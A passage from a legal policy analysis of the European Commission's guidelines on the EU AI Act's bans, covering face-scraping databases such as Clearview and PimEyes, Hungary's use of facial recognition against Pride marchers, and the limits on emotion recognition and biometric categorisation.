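The classification matters because the rules for retrospective RBI are much looser. Under Article 26(10), police can generally search recordings for a suspect if they obtain authorisation in advance or request it within 48 hours. They may not search in an untargeted way without any link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. These safeguards offer little protection for now because they are part of the high-risk regime, most of which the Digital Omnibus has postponed to December 2027. EDRi argued in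 2024 that retrospective use was in effect banned until member states changed their laws to meet the Act's conditions. The Commission says in paragraph 292 that the Act does not prohibit it.

### Would the scraping ban catch Clearview AI and PimEyes?

Facial recognition can identify people only if their faces are in a database, and Article 5(1)(e) bans building such databases through untargeted scraping of facial images. Unlike the ban on live RBI, this ban also covers selling the tools, applies to private companies as well as the police, and has no exceptions.

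The joint statement named Clearview AI, an American firm that sells police a face search based on pictures collected from the web, and PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public. According to EDRi and the other signatories, both companies claim to store only biographical information or web addresses, not facial images. The signatories feared that this claim would let the companies escape the ban on face scraping under the definition of a facial image database proposed in the consultation, and wanted the AI Office to delete that definition.

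The Commission kept a definition of "database" but made it broad. Under paragraph 226, a database is any collection of data or information organised for rapid search by computer. It may be temporary or decentralised, and it only has to be usable for facial recognition. Paragraph 232 gives the example of a company that scrapes faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, along with the page addresses, and converts the faces into mathematical representations. When a customer uploads a photo, the system looks for a match. The example clearly resembles Clearview, though the Commission does not name it. Given this example, a company would struggle to argue that it escapes the ban because it keeps numbers and links instead of pictures.

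PimEyes could more easily argue that it falls outside the ban, because in paragraph 233 the Commission says that an AI system that receives a picture of a person and searches the internet for matches is doing targeted scraping, and doubts that the matches would form a database. That reasoning fits a tool that searches the web for one face only after receiving the picture, but a search engine that answers within seconds has almost certainly collected and indexed millions of faces beforehand, including those of people nobody has yet searched for. By the Commission's own account, that earlier step is untargeted scraping, and in paragraph 231 it says that combining it with targeted searches does not make it lawful. If PimEyes works this way, the ban should cover it.

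Databases that already exist are a larger gap. The ban does not cover a collection that a company built before the ban took effect and no longer expands through untargeted scraping. Data protection law still applies to the collection (paragraph 236), and searching it is subject to other rules as well (paragraph 237). A frozen database loses value as people age and new faces appear, but its pictures may remain useful for years. On paper, data protection law is a reasonably strong substitute for the ban, since the Commission says it provides no legal basis for untargeted scraping to build face databases (paragraph 238).

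The signatories also asked that any face scraped from the internet or CCTV be linked to a crime. Otherwise, they warned, police could collect the faces of innocent people who appeared in the same footage as an offence. The Commission did not adopt this test. Under paragraph 229, scraping is targeted if the tool collects only the faces of specific individuals or a "pre-defined group", such as one criminal or a group of victims. This should protect bystanders, because a tool that collects every face in the footage is not limited to anyone in particular.

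The weak point is that the "pre-defined group" need not have any connection to a crime. Police could define the group as the members of a protest movement and collect their faces from social media. The Commission forbids building a general database group by group if the result is the same as untargeted scraping (paragraph 230), but a single database of activists might be allowed. Requiring a link to a crime would have closed that gap, but it would also have gone beyond the wording of the Act, which bans only untargeted scraping, and could have prevented a search for a missing person when nobody suspected a crime.

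### Hungary's Pride law

The ban on live RBI faced its first serious test six weeks after it took effect. Liberties recorded that on 18 March 2025 Hungary passed a law that banned gatherings displaying or promoting homosexuality and authorised facial recognition to monitor those who attended. Police could previously use the technology only for infractions punishable by detention. According to *HUNGARY*, from the monitoring platform Civic Space Watch, the new law extended its use to every infraction, even jaywalking, and parliament adopted the law in a single day.

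Attending a banned march falls far short of the serious crimes listed in the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch made this point in a petition to the Commission, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and would be the law's "first big test". National security would be a poor defence, because the Court of Justice reserves that term for threats on the scale of terrorism and a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking it. heise's *Pride parades* reported that Laura Caroli, who had worked on the negotiations for Benifei, rejected this defence in advance.

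A Commission spokesperson said that the legality of Hungary's plan would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. EDRi, ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union concluded in a joint legal analysis that Hungary's law probably violated the AI Act, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. The main difficulty was that outsiders did not know how quickly the police could obtain a match, and the groups asked the AI Office to find out.

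Even a 24-hour rule would only have stopped officers from identifying marchers during the march or later that day. Officers could still have searched the video a week later and posted out fines, which is all a government needs to discourage people from attending. Only a full ban on retrospective RBI would clearly have prevented that. EDRi and its allies still wanted such a ban, but the Act does not contain one.

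More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that they had also sought interim measures and that the Commission had not yet replied. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a record crowd, which ECNL puts at 200,000 to 300,000. ECNL also says people saw facial recognition vans there and at the later march in Pécs, although their presence does not prove that police identified anyone.

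Before the Pécs march, ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union used ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) to call for infringement proceedings, which allow the Commission to take a member state to court. EDRi then published the appeal on its site as ECNL's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025).

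The Commission does not appear to have opened such proceedings under the AI Act. The only sign of a formal exchange is a quotation on TrueQueer, an anonymous website, in which the Commission says it is "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities". If the quotation is genuine, the Commission had at least put questions to the Hungarian government. More than a year after the law passed, however, it had still not said publicly whether the law was compatible with the ban.

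The marchers instead got relief from a court ruling and a change of government. In April 2026 the Court of Justice found that the 2021 "child protection" law, on which the Pride ban rested, violated EU law, according to Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*. Viktor Orbán's government lost an election the same month. Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride* (2026) reported that the new government said Pride "must be made possible" but signalled that it would not repeal the restrictions at once. According to Robson's *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (2026), the 2026 march took place without restrictions, and the authorities had dropped proceedings against the organisers of the previous march.

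On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) describes new rules on content for minors but mentions no change to the rules on facial recognition, and Robson mentions none either. The power to use the technology for any infraction therefore seems to have outlasted the ban on Pride. ECNL wrote in 2026 that Hungary's use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged", and said it would support litigation if the new government left the law in place.

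## When is inferring emotions or sensitive traits from the body banned?

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but allows it under conditions. Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation meant to infer traits such as race or religion from a person's body.

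### What is wrong with reading emotions?

Emotion recognition software measures bodily signals, such as facial expression, tone of voice or heart rate, and turns them into a label such as "angry" or "bored". The label can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate, since a person may frown because they are angry, concentrating or facing bright sunlight. In recital 44, lawmakers expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. People show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always show an emotion the same way.

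In the joint statement, EDRi and the other signatories called the science fundamentally flawed and the tools highly intrusive. They warned of life-threatening consequences, especially in policing, migration, and health and safety. They gave no example, but software could, for instance, wrongly mark a man as aggressive and lead armed officers to approach him expecting violence. Access Now argued in its own answers that aggression detection is racially biased. It also cited HireVue, a video interview system that it said had discriminated against disabled applicants, including deaf people and stroke survivors.

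In the answers CEPS summarised, defenders of the technology mentioned detecting fatigue in drivers, distress in patients and stress in air traffic controllers. Other respondents asked whether they could use chatbots that adapt to a customer's mood, or software that monitors pupils' engagement. The European Commission adds that autistic people could use such a system to understand what their colleagues feel.

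Some of these uses need no defence, because recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. The autism example is harder to dismiss, since someone who struggles to read faces may prefer an imperfect aid to none. But the software would analyse the user's colleagues, who have no medical need for it, and the user would have difficulty noticing its mistakes. ECNL noted that some disability advocates have criticised claims of therapeutic benefit.

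The scientific doubts apply just as much outside work and education. Lawmakers singled out those two settings because of the imbalance of power in them, but as Access Now pointed out, the imbalance is most extreme in policing and migration. While the Act was still a draft, the EU's data protection bodies proposed banning emotion inference except in very specific cases such as health (Digital Watch, *EU data protection bodies call for ban on use of AI*). Lawmakers chose a narrower ban, and guidelines cannot widen it. In the Council of Europe publication *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*, Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) criticised that choice, noting that police with a valid legal basis could still use emotion recognition while interrogating a suspect.

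Access Now and ECNL argued that the existing wording could cover iBorderCtrl, a pilot project meant to predict whether travellers were telling the truth in immigration interviews. They said the system operated in a workplace because border guards would use it in their jobs. The article gives this some support, since it protects "a natural person" and does not mention employees. But by the same reasoning, the ban would protect every customer in every shop, which the Commission's examples rule out.

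### Can "aggression detection" pass as a safety tool?

The main request from EDRi and its fellow signatories was about the exception for medical and safety reasons. They wanted the guidelines to separate legitimate medical equipment, such as heart monitors, from systems that supposedly identify emotions, such as "aggression detection". They argued that none of these emotion systems should be exempt from the ban as a health and safety tool.

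Taken literally, this would mean the exception exempts nothing that the article bans. A heart monitor does not infer emotions, so the article never banned it. Access Now ran into the same problem when it asked for the safety exception to cover only fatigue detection, which it had just said is not emotion recognition. Courts are reluctant to read a clause in a way that gives it no effect. ECNL wanted the Commission to delete its reference to "therapeutic" uses, but that reference comes from recital 44.

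The European Commission kept the exception and interpreted it narrowly:

- Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.
- Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud.
- Employers and schools may not monitor general stress or wellbeing, or use AI to detect burnout or depression.
- Any permitted use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and employers must consider less intrusive methods.

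An employer may, for example, measure stress or lack of concentration in workers who handle dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the data to judge their performance. Shrishak and Pénicaud add that a CE mark is necessary but not sufficient, and that each use requires a written expert opinion beforehand. The Commission lists such an opinion only as a possible safeguard. Its autism example fits the CE mark requirement poorly, because an aid for reading colleagues' faces is not obviously a medical device.

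The signatories wanted a rule on aggression detection in schools but did not get a clear answer. The European Commission says that a system counts as emotion recognition if it infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent. A school could reply that preventing an assault is a matter of safety, which the Commission defines as protecting life and health. The school would still have to show that the system was strictly necessary, and opponents have a good argument that it is not, because its accuracy is doubtful and more staff might do the job better.

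The ban does not cover aggression detection at a stadium. The European Commission reasons in paragraph 270 of its guidelines that such a system does not mainly target employees, even if it also scans the security staff. Operators must take steps to avoid screening staff and make sure that staff suffer no disadvantage, but the Commission accepts that some screening is unavoidable.

This is awkward, because paragraph 254 lists stadiums as workplaces and the article does not mention a system's "primary objective". The Commission had to add that limit. It is a practical one, because without something like it, a single steward in view of the camera could make a crowd monitoring system unlawful.

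### One voice tool in a call centre

Suppose that a call centre has a program that can score any voice for anger. Under the European Commission's guidelines, its legality depends on whose voice it scores and what happens to the result:

| What the program does | Does Article 5(1)(f) ban it? |
|---|---|
| Scores employees' voices for their managers | Yes |
| Scores job applicants' voices during interviews | Yes |
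| Scores employees' voices for their own training, with no effect on their jobs | No |
| Scores callers' voices to help employees cope with angry customers | No |

The program is equally unreliable in all four cases. The best argument for treating callers differently is that, unlike employees, they can hang up, although a person disputing a rejected insurance claim may not feel free to. Data protection law still covers callers, and Shrishak and Pénicaud urge equality bodies to protect customers because the ban does not. The postponed high-risk rules should eventually help too.

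The European Commission also added the training exception. It requires that the results not be shared with human resources staff or influence assessment or promotion, but employees will find this hard to check. The Commission does not discuss a manager who ranks employees by how angry their callers sound, in which case the program would infer only the callers' emotions but the employees would bear the consequences.

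The definition of a workplace is broad, covering volunteers, trainees and the self-employed, as well as recruitment and probation. The ban also applies to software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even if the stated aim is to prevent conflict. In education, the ban covers online teaching and admission tests. A language app that recognises emotions is lawful if people use it privately, but not if a school requires it.

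The Commission limits the ban to biometric data, which still leaves a large gap. Article 5(1)(f) does not contain that limit. The Commission took it from the Act's general definition of emotion recognition to keep the rules consistent. The Dutch data protection authority also linked emotion recognition to biometric data when it asked for comments on the ban in late 2024, as DataGuidance reported. The limit is defensible, but it has odd results. An employer may not infer stress from the rhythm of somebody's typing, because typing patterns are biometric, but can apparently use software to look for signs of unhappiness in the text of the same person's emails.

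To close other ways around the ban, ECNL wanted the definition to include judgements such as "suspicious" or "untrustworthy", and the European Commission partly agreed. Under its guidelines, emotions include intentions, and a company cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". ECNL also wanted to include smiles, but the Commission refused. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, as long as the software does not infer that they are happy, although a manager who receives the count can still draw that conclusion.

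ECNL also argued that the ban covered Rosalyn, an exam-monitoring system that monitors students' eye movements, voices and keystrokes for signs of cheating. But under the guidelines, schools may track students' eyes during an online exam if the software does not also infer emotions such as anxiety.

Campaigners can still seek stricter rules for workers at national level. The European Commission says a member state could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

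### Which traits does the ban on biometric categorisation cover?

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer any of a fixed list of traits: race, sex life, sexual orientation, trade union membership, and political, religious or philosophical views. The European Commission gives the examples of a system that guesses social media users' politics from their photos and sends them targeted messages, and one that is said to deduce religion from faces or tattoos. Claiming that a system can infer such a trait is enough for the ban to apply, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that its product does not work.

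Clothing does not count as biometric data. This ban therefore does not cover a camera system that picks out people wearing headscarves or crosses, although a headscarf is probably better evidence of religion than the shape of a face. The ban also does not cover systems that categorise a whole group without looking at individuals, a limit that ECNL had feared would become a loophole.

EDRi and the other signatories wanted the ban to cover deductions about ethnicity and gender identity, because these could lead to inferences about race and about sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission did not say that the ban covers these deductions. In section 8.2.3 of its guidelines, which explains the list of traits, it repeats the Act's list and calls it "limited". Just before that, it gives an example of software that estimates people's "age, gender, ethnicity", but adds that such software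 is banned only if it meets every condition in the article.

The case for reading "race" to include ethnicity is strong, because software developers often do not separate the two. Access Now cited DeepFace, a software library whose functions include "race/ethnicity prediction". If a company could avoid the ban by renaming the output, banning the inference of race would achieve very little. A company could argue that lawmakers left ethnicity out on purpose, since EU data protection law names racial and ethnic origin separately. But in its English overview, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur already writes "ethnicity" where the Act has "race". That may be only a choice of words, but a company in Germany would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

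The question matters for asylum seekers because Germany's migration office uses software that analyses their dialects to check where they come from. Access Now and ECNL argued that this infers ethnicity, and therefore race. The Commission says that inferring race from a voice is banned, but that analysing crime victims' DNA for their origin is not. The migration office could argue that it, too, is looking only for origin. Even a guideline that covered ethnicity might not settle the case, because several ethnic groups can share a dialect.

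Gender identity is harder to fit into the text because it is distinct from sexual orientation, and knowing one does not reveal the other. The ban already applies if a system infers gender identity as a step towards guessing sexual orientation. If the system infers only gender identity, the signatories' reading would add a trait to a closed list. Liberties made the same request without explaining how the existing words could cover gender identity.

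### Who may label and filter biometric data?

The final dispute is about the grammar of the exception in Article 5(1)(g), which begins with "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and ends with "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In its consultation, the AI Office had described the exception as covering labelling and filtering, "including in the field of law enforcement". EDRi and its allies called this wrong and said that the whole exception applies only to law enforcement. Liberties pointed out that "including" does not appear in the article.

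The disagreement depends on how much of the sentence the last six words govern:

| Reading | Who may label or filter? | Who may categorise? |
|---|---|---|
| The words govern the whole exception (the signatories) | Law enforcement only | Law enforcement only |
| The words govern only "categorizing" | Anyone | Law enforcement only |

The European Commission kept the wider exception for labelling and filtering in the final guidelines, and the Act's wording supports it. The words about law enforcement are next to "categorizing", while "any" suggests that labelling and filtering have no such limit. Recital 30 is clearer: it says that sorting images by hair or eye colour "can for example be used in the area of law enforcement". Liberties is right about the missing word, but "for example" has much the same effect as that word would.

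The narrower reading, which limited the exception to law enforcement, could also have stopped work that campaigners against discrimination would want. Developers may need to label faces by ethnic group to find out whether a dataset leaves some groups out, and the Commission defends the exception partly on this ground. The police, whose use of biometric data worries EDRi most, would have kept their exemption.

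Access Now argued more usefully in its own answers that the exception should cover only attributes already recorded in a dataset, so that nobody could use it to infer new ones. This would restrict the police as well as companies. But the article allows labelling "based on biometric data", which suggests that the labels can come from the faces themselves.

The European Commission's policing examples are mostly uncontroversial. Officers may filter images of child sexual abuse by age, gender, eye colour or scars to identify victims, and compare the hands of abusers to find suspects. None of the examples involves race. EU law on police data already forbids profiling that leads to racial discrimination, but the Commission does not say whether officers may sort a lawfully acquired set of faces by inferred race.
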